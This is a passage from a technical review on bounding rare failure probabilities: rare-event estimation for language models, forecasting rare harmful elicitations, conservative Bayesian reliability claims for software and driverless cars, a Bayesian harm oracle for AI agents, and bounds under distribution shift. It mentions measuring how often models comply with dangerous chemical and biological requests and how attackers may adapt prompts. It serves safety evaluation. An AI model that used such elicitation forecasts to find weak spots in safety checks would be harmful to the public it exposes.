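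The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token. It doesn't require an input that causes the failure. The best version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

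Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both approaches beat counting. But many of the raw estimates were zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't score, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a scoring rule that accepts zeros. They criticised the recombination step because uncorrelated parts need not be independent, and found that it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Their alternative divides a rare event into stages, much as some simulation methods do. If one in ten samples passes each of six stages, the probability is 10⁻⁶. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and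 four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it errs on the high side. The staged method assumes that a fitted distribution describes the model's activations well even in the extremes.

All these estimates depend on artificial input distributions. Wu and Hilton used eight, including English words in random order and strings of hexadecimal characters, and drew each token independently. A probability of 10⁻⁸ over shuffled words isn't a failure rate for real conversations. The estimates are also for a single token, while the failures that worry developers may take a whole conversation or a series of actions.

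Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with larger models and whole questions. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once, so each question has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The method measures this for every test question, takes the ten highest values, and extrapolates to the values that a larger set of questions would contain. It fits a straight line,

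ln(share of questions with a score above ψ) = aψ + b, where ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and p is the elicitation probability. Suppose that among 1,000 questions, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁴ and the top 0.1% above 10⁻³. Between these two points −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, the worst of 100,000 questions should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

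The researchers tested this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of the worst question among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts of how many questions would exceed a given elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of six or seven. The method underestimated the worst question's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

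Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete responses and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were also much larger.

The forecasts apply to questions from the same source as the test questions. In the misuse experiments, that source was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a fixed instruction to write such requests. Jones and colleagues did not test a change of source, and they warn that real attackers may adapt their questions to the model. Their forecasts reached at most about a thousand times the size of the test set, so extending the line from 1,000 questions to a billion assumes that it stays straight over a further thousandfold range. The method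 gives no confidence bound, and because it uses only ten questions, a different random sample could noticeably change the forecast.

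## Turning failure-free operation into a Bayesian claim

If the delivery vehicle completes 1,000 random test trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. The assessor also needs a prior to calculate the probability that the vehicle will fail on its next trip, or that its failure rate is below one in a million.

### Updating on a run without failures

Let p be the unknown failure rate and f(p) the density of the prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of n failure-free trips, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

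posterior density = (1 − p)ⁿ · f(p) ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ · f(p) dp, with the integral over all rates from 0 to 1.

Before rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, 1,000 failure-free trips divide the probability assigned to a failure rate of 1% per trip by about 23,000, but reduce the probability assigned to a rate of 10⁻⁶ by only 0.1%. The tests can therefore nearly rule out a bad vehicle but hardly help distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

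An assessor can take two figures from the posterior. The probability that the failure rate is below a target is the share of the posterior below that target. The probability that the next trip fails is the average of the rate over the whole posterior. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁶, and an assessor is 99% sure that the rate is 10⁻⁹ and gives the other 1% to a rate of 10⁻². The probability that the rate is below the target is then 99%, but the probability that the next trip fails is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% given to the higher rate.

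### One test record and three priors

A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so f(p) = 1. The integral of (1 − p)ⁿ is then 1 ÷ (n + 1), and the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ is 1 ÷ [(n + 1)(n + 2)]. The probability that the next trip fails is

1 ÷ (n + 2) = 1 ÷ 1,002 ≈ 10⁻³.

Now suppose the assessor gives a 50% probability to a perfect vehicle, one whose failure rate is exactly zero, and spreads the other 50% uniformly. A perfect vehicle always passes the tests and never fails afterwards, so it adds ½ to the denominator and nothing to the numerator:

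Dividing ½ · 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] by ½ + ½ · 1/(n + 1) gives 1/(n + 2)², which is about 10⁻⁶.

A more cautious assessor keeps the 50% on perfection but places the rest wherever it makes a failure on the next trip most likely. The worst choice is a single rate q, because any spread would mix q with less damaging rates. The probability of failure is then

q(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [1 + (1 − q)ⁿ].

The probability that the next trip fails is highest at an intermediate q, because a tiny q makes failures rare and a large q would have been exposed by the tests. If we write u for nq and approximate (1 − q)ⁿ as e^(−u), this probability becomes u ÷ [n(e^u + 1)]. It peaks where (u − 1)e^u = 1, at u ≈ 1.28. For n = 1,000, the worst q is therefore about 1.3 × 10⁻³, and the probability that the next trip fails is about 0.28 ÷ n, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

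| Prior | Next trip fails | Rate is below 10⁻⁶ | Failure-free trips needed to bring the next-trip figure to 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| Half perfect, half uniform | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Half perfect, rest as bad as possible | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.02% | 280,000 |

The two assessors who give perfection a 50% chance have seen the same tests, but their probabilities of failure on the next trip differ by a factor of 280 because they disagree about how often an imperfect vehicle would fail. If its failure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it has a 99.9% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 trips, so a clean record almost rules out an imperfect vehicle. If it fails on average once in 780 trips, it has a 28% chance of a clean record. The uniform assumption is hard to defend here, because a developer is unlikely to submit a vehicle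 that fails on half its trips.

The 50.02% in the table comes from a different prior. To get the lowest probability that the rate is below 10⁻⁶, the assessor must put the remaining half of the prior probability just above 10⁻⁶, where 1,000 tests would probably reveal no failures. An assessor who reused q = 1.3 × 10⁻³ would report 78%, which is far too high for a conservative figure.

### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

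In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini argued that this dependence on the prior puts "ultra-high" requirements, such as the 10⁻⁹ per hour for flight control, beyond proof. They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate and described prior belief about that rate with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

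[(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ.

They represented an observer with almost no prior knowledge by treating all failure rates as equally likely, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then reduces to t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has about even odds of running another 1,000 without one. For even odds of running 10⁹ hours without a failure, it must first run for 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

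Stronger prior beliefs shorten the test needed, but only because they already contain most of the conclusion. Suppose an observer wants a failure-free test of only 1,000 hours to establish a 50% chance that a program will run for another million hours without failing. One prior that achieves this has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Before the test begins, this prior already gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, so the test adds about four percentage points.

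Littlewood and Strigini then looked for evidence that could justify such beliefs. They considered the record of a good development process. If a process has produced n successful systems in n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve. They also considered mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Gradual improvement works for some machines, but a software fix can introduce a new fault. They concluded that combining all this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

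Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the argument after 20 years. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, correcting readers who believed they had set a fixed one such as 10⁻⁴. They also argued that because inspections and proofs aim to leave no faults, they are evidence that a program may be perfect, and don't directly support a particular non-zero rate such as 10⁻⁵. This affects which priors are reasonable.

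### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

Few assessors could justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴. Infinitely many priors fit such a belief, so the assessor takes the worst result that any of them gives after updating on the test record. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

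Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, illustrate the need for this with Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Experts disagreed about whether the evidence for its protection software supported a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ after a review of the whole plant, and later tests supported that figure. At one stage, some people seem to have reasoned that anyone fairly confident of 10⁻⁴ could safely treat 10⁻³ as true.

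The paper shows how much confidence that step requires. If an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the rate is below y, the worst prior puts 1 − x at exactly y and x on certain failure. The probability that the next demand fails can then be as high as

x + y − xy.

If an assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is still about 0.01, because the remaining 1% allows for a system that always fails. That is ten times the supposedly safe figure of 10⁻³. To justify 10⁻³ from a belief that the rate is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in that belief.

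A few failure-free tests can greatly reduce the worst-case failure probability. With 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, this probability falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands, because a very bad system would probably have failed by then. But it can never fall below 5 × 10⁻⁴, however long the test, because the stated belief allows the rate to be exactly 5 × 10⁻⁴.

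Bishop and colleagues remove this floor by letting the assessor assign some probability to the system being perfect. They think experts would find it easier to argue that a simple, well-checked system may be completely correct than that a complex one has a tiny failure rate. Suppose the 99% is made up of 90% for perfection and 9% for failure rates between 0 and 5 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the worst-case failure probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

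For longer tests, their formula for this case gives too low a failure probability. It keeps the 9% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but a system that bad would probably fail within a few thousand demands. After 10,000 successes, moving the 9% to a rate near 10⁻⁴ raises the failure probability about tenfold, from 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

The method also protects only against errors in the prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when prior evidence is weak and the assessor allows for correlated tests, a long run without failures can even reduce confidence. Such a run is more likely if each success makes the next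 more likely, and in that case it reveals little about the failure rate.

Missing details in the records are another problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a log that counts a safety monitor's failures without separating missed dangers from false alarms. It shows that attempts to use such data cautiously can still produce optimistic claims.

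### Fewer miles for driverless cars, at a price

Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied conservative inference to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), and Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended the work in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They asked how many miles the cars would have to drive without a death to give 95% posterior confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

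Before the road tests, the assessor has confidence θ that the cars have reached an engineering goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times safer than human drivers. The worst prior puts θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the human rate. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the number of miles n must satisfy

[θ ÷ (1 − θ)] · e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ · n) = 19.

The number of failure-free miles the cars need depends on θ, the assessor's confidence before road testing. If θ is 10%, they need 476 million miles. At 50%, they need 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's frequentist figure of 275 million. At 90%, they need 69 million, a quarter of that figure, and at 95% they need no road tests.

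After a death, the same theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles for an assessor who started out 90% confident that the cars had reached their goal, compared with 435 million by the frequentist method. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres burst and engines fail. After a death, the worst prior puts all of that 90% at this limit, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the belief that the cars reached their goal.

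They also considered moving the cars to a second city after 69 million miles in the first without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the cars need another 19 million miles there. If that confidence is only 80%, they need about 170 million, more than the claim required in the first city. The assessor had 90% confidence that the cars met their goal in the first city but has no such direct belief about the second, so driving there has to overcome the 20% doubt about the move.

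### Claiming safety for a limited period

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make only about a thousand test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights. But regulators don't need to know on the first day that a fleet will be safe for its whole life. They can begin by asking for confidence in the first six months of a small fleet, then use that experience to support confidence in the next six months of a larger one.

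Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this practice into a calculation. Let P be the prior probability that the system is perfect. If it has run for T demands without an accident, the probability that it survives another t is at least the smallest value, over all rates q, of

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T + t)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

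Littlewood and Strigini's observer had even odds of seeing a second failure-free period as long as the first. With a 50% prior belief that the system is perfect, the probability of that second period rises to at least 83%, and with an 82% belief it reaches 95%. A 92% belief gives 95% confidence in failure-free operation for five times as long as the system has already run. The researchers call the length of future operation for which the chosen confidence holds the "confidence horizon". A horizon a hundred times as long as the record requires a prior belief of about 95%, which is already about the target confidence, so the record adds almost nothing.

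A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so a horizon of five times past operation lasts only √6 − 1, or 1.45, times as long as the fleet has existed. In one example, five vehicles run for two years before the factory starts adding ten a month, and the horizon then drops to 10 months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. An operator can use the method to decide how quickly to expand.

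The calculation applies only while there are no accidents. A single accident caused by the system proves that it isn't perfect, so there is no longer a horizon. For cars on public roads, the researchers replace perfection with a very low accident rate, such as 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. This approximation works while the fleet's total distance is short. Over a million kilometres, a rate of 10⁻⁸ adds at most one percentage point to the probability of an accident.

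### What could justify a strong prior for a learned system

The savings in these examples depend on believing that the system is perfect or nearly perfect. The case for that belief rests mainly on how engineers build the whole vehicle. Makers of driverless cars commonly add a safety monitor, a separate and simpler program that can, for instance, brake when a laser sensor detects an obstacle too close ahead. Engineers can check this program with conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the share of similarly verified systems that proved, after long use, to have no safety faults. If all n of those systems had no safety faults, the formula (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) would give the confidence, so 90% would require eight systems. Simulated driving and formal checks of the neural networks might add some support.

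However, nobody can derive a learned detector's behaviour from a written design and check each step. Developers also usually know that the detector isn't perfect, because it makes errors on ordinary test sets. The belief must therefore rest on the monitor, and how well the monitor works depends on which failures it has to catch. Retraining the detector changes those failures, and traffic can produce dangers that no simple rule recognises. Even conventional software that went through expensive checks has had serious faults. According to Bishop and colleagues, early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

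A belief that a system is perfect also applies only to a particular environment. If the delivery vehicle switches to smaller wheels, for example, and the assessor keeps the old prior, a long failure-free record from before the switch will make a false claim look stronger.

A strong prior seems defensible for a slow vehicle in a closed factory, with a monitor that stops it for anything in its path. Bishop and colleagues also find a substantial probability of perfection plausible for such vehicles, but not for cars sold to the public. For a billing chatbot, engineers could verify a filter that blocks every account number except the customer's own. But they have no comparable rule for recognising an invented refund policy, so a high prior belief that the chatbot never invents one would have little justification.

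### Priors over models of the world

Some researchers would put the prior on theories of how the world works instead of on a single failure rate. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, studies a system that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause harm. The system gives each theory in a list a prior weight and updates the weights as it observes the world. Each theory implies its own probability of harm from the action. The aim is to bound the true probability of harm without knowing which theory is correct.

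The proof starts from the inverse of the true theory's weight. If the true theory generates the data, this quantity doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever exceeds 1 ÷ δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always keeps at least a fraction δ of its prior weight, and at every step

true probability of harm ≤ largest value of (current weight × harm probability) for any theory ÷ (δ × prior weight of the true theory).

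If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 5%, the division multiplies the largest product by 2,000. The bound may also fail with probability δ, so a claim that the total probability of harm is below 10⁻⁶ must include δ. If δ and the bound each account for half of the 10⁻⁶, every theory's product must be below 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A theory with a current weight of one in a thousand and a harm probability of one in a million has a product 400,000 times that limit.

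If the true theory has a prior weight of 10⁻⁶ instead of 1%, the bound becomes 10,000 times weaker. If it has no weight, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. More data can't help, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the existing weight, so a weight of zero stays zero. For example, if every theory assumes that obstacles stand upright, the system can become very confident in a wrong theory and approve a path over a fallen scooter.

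Bengio and colleagues assume that the true theory is among the candidates. In case it has little weight, they offer a second bound, which is the highest harm probability among all theories whose posterior weight is above a cut-off. If the cut-off is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in this group with probability at least 1 − δ. A lower cut-off allows for a true theory with a smaller prior weight, but it also keeps more false theories, any of which can make the system reject a harmless action. Whoever sets the cut-off still has to guess how small the true theory's prior weight might be.

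A very broad list of theories is less likely to leave out the true one. One could include every computer program and halve the prior weight for each extra bit of length. Any theory that a program can express then has some weight, but a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is too small for the bound to be useful in practice.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a wider framework in which a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that an AI system meets a safety specification. The guarantee holds relative to a world model, a set of such models or a probability distribution over them. Because a model may be imperfect, the proposal is to overestimate what could happen, where feasible. For the delivery vehicle, engineers might allow a pedestrian to run in any direction at any humanly possible speed, which would cover the real pedestrian's movement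 without predicting it. Under the proposal, the model also needs only enough detail for the specification and the intended use.

This works when engineers know what to exaggerate, but a generous limit on pedestrians' speed doesn't help with a kind of obstacle that nobody included. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that even a model that predicts well may not be enough, because errors in the observations, the memory or the execution of a plan can still lead to an unsafe action.

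## Carrying a bound from the test distribution to deployment

Suppose the tests support a failure rate of p = 10⁻⁶ under the reference distribution, and the system will be used somewhere else. An engineer cannot bound q, its failure rate in deployment, from p alone. If the new city contained only trips on which the vehicle fails, q would be 1. The engineer therefore also needs a fact or an assumption about how far the two distributions differ.

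Deployment can differ from testing in the mix of inputs, in the correct response to a given input, or in both. Methods that use only unlabelled inputs from deployment can correct for a new mix, but they can't detect that the correct response has changed, as it did for low kerbs when the delivery vehicle got smaller wheels. The bounds below cover both changes if the distributions describe inputs together with their correct responses, but somebody then has to label inputs from deployment to measure the difference between the distributions.

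### Four bounds from one failure rate

Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the reference distribution and D(x) its probability in deployment. The density ratio, w(x) = D(x) ÷ P(x), is how many times likelier the input is in deployment. For a fixed detector,

q = Σ F(x) · D(x) = Σ F(x) · w(x) · P(x).

If the density ratio is at most B for every input, each term in the sum grows by at most a factor of B, so q ≤ Bp.

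Three other measures summarise the whole difference between the distributions in one number:

- The chi-square divergence is the average of (w(x) − 1)² over inputs from the reference distribution.
- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln w(x) over inputs from deployment. Its unit is the nat.
- The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.

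To turn these into bounds, sort all inputs into two groups, those on which the system fails and those on which it succeeds. Sorting can't increase any of the three measures, so the difference between p and q as two-outcome probabilities is no larger than the difference between the full distributions. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use the same reduction for a broad family of divergences. For a chi-square divergence of C, it gives

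(q − p)² ÷ [p(1 − p)] ≤ C, so q ≤ p + √[C · p(1 − p)].

For a KL divergence of K, q can be as large as the solution of

q ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)] = K.

If the total variation distance is d, then q ≤ p + d follows from the definition. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) proves the same result for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, which covers systems whose answers are partly random.

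| Measure | Example value | Highest possible q when p = 10⁻⁶ | Largest value that keeps q within 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| Chi-square divergence | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KL divergence | 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats |
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last three bounds are weak because a rare event can become much more common even when the overall distribution changes little. For example, a chi-square divergence of 1 allows failing inputs to be a thousand times as common in deployment as in testing while almost everything else stays the same. More careful algebra wouldn't tighten these bounds, because for each one there is a deployment distribution that reaches it.

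In the driverless taxi example, the bound depends heavily on which measure of the shift is used. The collision rate rose from just under 10⁻⁶ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ when the share of trips with heavy rain rose from 1% to 5%. The largest density ratio is 5, for rainy trips, so the first bound is 5 × 10⁻⁶, close to the actual rate. The other bounds are much looser. The chi-square divergence of 0.16 gives a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁴, the KL divergence of 0.041 nats gives 5 × 10⁻³, and the total variation distance of 0.04 gives 4 × 10⁻².

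Total variation has the advantage of staying finite when deployment contains something the tests did not. In the kerb example, the pair "low kerb, obstacle" never occurred in the tests, so the density ratio and both divergences are infinite. The total variation distance is only 10⁻⁴, the share of frames that show such a kerb, so the bound p + d is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, close to the actual failure probability in deployment.

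But total variation is hard to estimate directly, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. The paper describes an older measure by Ben-David and colleagues that ignores differences irrelevant to a chosen family of models. This measure is never larger than total variation and can be estimated from unlabelled samples alone. Bounds based on estimated differences can still fail. *ODD* (2025) bounds a model's error by examining where the two distributions overlap. Its bound usually failed no more often than the stated probability allowed, but at some settings it failed more often.

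### Reweighting the test results

Testers who know every input's density ratio can do better than multiply by the largest one. They can weight each test result by its own ratio and take the average, as in importance sampling. When the taxi moves to a city with 5% heavy rain, a dry trip has a weight of 0.96 and a rainy trip a weight of 5. The taxi's one dry collision and nine rainy ones in ten million test trips then give a collision probability of (0.96 + 45) ÷ 10,000,000, the same 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ as before.

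Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a popular rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tests that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is roughly n ÷ (1 + C), where C is again the chi-square divergence. The taxi's ten million trips count as 8.6 million. If one test in 10,000 had a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size would be about a hundredth of n.

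For rare failures, this rule can be much too optimistic. Suppose the delivery vehicle completes 3.0 million trips without a failure, 1% of them in heavy rain, and then moves to a city with 5% heavy rain. The effective sample size is 2.6 million, so the rule gives a 95% bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. But only 30,000 trips were in heavy rain, so the failure rate there could be as high as 10⁻⁴. With 5% of trips at that rate, the overall rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁶.

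Testers usually have to estimate the ratios, often by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a 0.75 probability of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Tibshirani and colleagues used random forests (averages of many decision trees), which sometimes gave a probability of 1 and so made the ratio infinite. They therefore kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. That is sensible for a target of 90%, but it could hide that a rare kind of input has become a thousand times as common.

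*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) splits the error of a reweighted estimate into two parts, one from wrong ratios and one from the limited sample. Running more tests with the same wrong ratios reduces only the second part. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists the conditions that reweighting needs, including unchanged responses, tests that cover everything in deployment, and ratios below some limit. It stress-tests each condition in simulations.

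### Inputs that the tests never produced

Suppose 0.1% of trips in the new city are in snow and none of the tests were. There are no snowy results to reweight, so the average describes only the other 99.9% of trips, and the calculation doesn't show that the snowy trips are missing. If a share e of deployment is of an untested kind, every input of that kind might cause a failure, so the worst-case bound on q is at least e. Here e is 10⁻³, a thousand times the limit. Without further evidence about snow, the operator could support a claim of 10⁻⁶ only if fewer than one trip in a million were snowy.

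The operator could test in snow, argue for a lower failure rate there, or suspend the service when it snows. Any of these would have to be very effective to meet the limit of 10⁻⁶. Even if the operator argued convincingly that the taxi collides on no more than one snowy trip in 1,000, that rate would use up the whole limit. If the operator suspended the service but failed to recognise 1% of snowy trips in time, those untested trips would still make up 10⁻⁵ of all trips, ten times the limit.

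Someone must also decide what counts as a kind of input. Two camera frames almost never match pixel for pixel, so strictly speaking almost every frame in deployment is untested. Grouping frames under a label such as "heavy rain" assumes that the tested frames represent the rest of the group.

Even when there is no shift, the tests can lack a kind of input because it is rare. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined Jones and colleagues' method, which forecasts the worst deployment input by extending a line through the highest test scores. They prove that the forecast can be far too low if the tests lack a rare, risky kind of input. They also tried the method on real prompts that WildChat labels as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they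 tested. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast fits, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Because this changes the model, it doesn't help someone assessing a finished one.

### Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a new profile

If engineers can divide use into classes and count the tests in each, they don't need a density ratio for every input. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived a bound this way for nuclear protection systems, which must respond to several kinds of plant incident. Besides the usual assumptions behind a bound from a failure-free record, their method assumes that the classes don't overlap and that each class has the same failure rate in operation as in testing, so only the mix of classes may change.

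Let class i have nᵢ tests, an unknown failure rate rᵢ and a share sᵢ of real use. The probability that every test succeeds is the product of the terms (1 − rᵢ)^nᵢ, which is at most e^(−Σ nᵢrᵢ). For 95% confidence, we keep every set of failure rates that gives a clean record at least a 5% chance. All of these satisfy

Σ nᵢrᵢ ≤ ln(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 3.0.

The bound is the largest value of Σ sᵢrᵢ that this constraint permits. We can think of the 3.0 as a budget. Raising the failure rate of class i costs nᵢ per unit and adds sᵢ to the overall rate, so the worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the most use per test:

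q ≤ 3.0 × (largest value of sᵢ ÷ nᵢ).

When each class has the same share in deployment as in testing, the bound is 3.0 ÷ n. Otherwise it is 3.0 ÷ n multiplied by the largest density ratio of any class. For the delivery vehicle in the rainier city, 3.0 × 0.05 ÷ 30,000 gives the same 5 × 10⁻⁶ as before. If a class has no tests, its failures can't appear in the test results, so the worst case sets its failure rate to 1 and adds its whole deployment share to the bound.

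In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, with six tests in the rarest class. The 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 0.001 if the profile is right. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the formula gives a bound of 0.051, and an exact calculation gives 0.040. An earlier published formula gives 0.002, about a twentieth of the exact figure.

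Relatively few extra tests, in the right classes, can lower the bound for deployment. With 300 more tests of the rarest class, a tenth of the original total, the bound is at most 0.0022 after a ten-point rise in any class's share. With 300 more tests of every class, it stays at 0.001 as long as no share rises by more than ten points. The delivery vehicle would need another 120,000 failure-free trips in heavy rain to bring its bound back to 10⁻⁶.

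The weak point is the assumption that the failure rate within each class stays the same in deployment. If "heavy rain" meant brief showers in the old city but means monsoon downpours in the new one, the old heavy-rain tests no longer represent the conditions in that class.

### Prediction sets under shift

Some methods let the system give a less definite answer when it is unsure. In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of answers, such as "stop sign or no-entry sign", that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability (the coverage). The developer takes labelled examples that the model did not train on and, for each one, scores how badly the correct answer fits the model's prediction. For 90% coverage, the developer sets a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new input, the model returns every answer whose score is within the threshold. A failure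 is a set that leaves out the correct answer.

The guarantee holds for any model, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the labelled examples and the new input would be equally likely in any order. Covariate shift violates this requirement. Tibshirani and colleagues restored the guarantee by weighting each score by its density ratio before setting the threshold. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, resampled to create an artificial shift. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction had an average coverage of 82.2%. Weighting raised the average to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones, though coverage varied more from trial to trial.

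These methods need a great deal of data for rare failures. With fewer than 999,999 labelled examples, the threshold for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is infinite, so the set contains every possible answer. An input with a density ratio of 10 would require about ten million examples.

Distributionally robust methods protect against every distribution within a chosen distance of the original one, so they don't need to know the new distribution. Cauchois and colleagues do this for conformal prediction by raising the threshold, which protects against changes in the correct responses as well as in the inputs. To guarantee 90% coverage for every shift with a chi-square divergence of up to 1, the developer must aim for 99.2% coverage on the original distribution. To guarantee a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ in deployment for the same set of shifts, the original rate would have to be about 10⁻¹².

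Somebody also has to choose the distance. Cauchois and colleagues find the regions of the existing data where the model does worst and make the distance large enough to protect those. They call this well motivated but heuristic, and it can't reveal dangers that are missing from the data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes a different set of possible shifts, in which every case may change slightly and a share ρ of cases may change completely. The method's target coverage must then be higher by ρ, so a claim of 10⁻⁶ requires ρ to be below 10⁻⁶.

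A labelled sample from deployment makes it possible to guarantee average coverage without any assumption about the shift. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses one part of the sample to train a second model that predicts where the original model will fail, and the other part to set the threshold. The prediction sets can still fail nearly always for some group, though the second model is meant to make that less likely. A small sample is enough for 90% coverage, but a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ still requires at least 999,999 examples.

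### Coverage under real shifts

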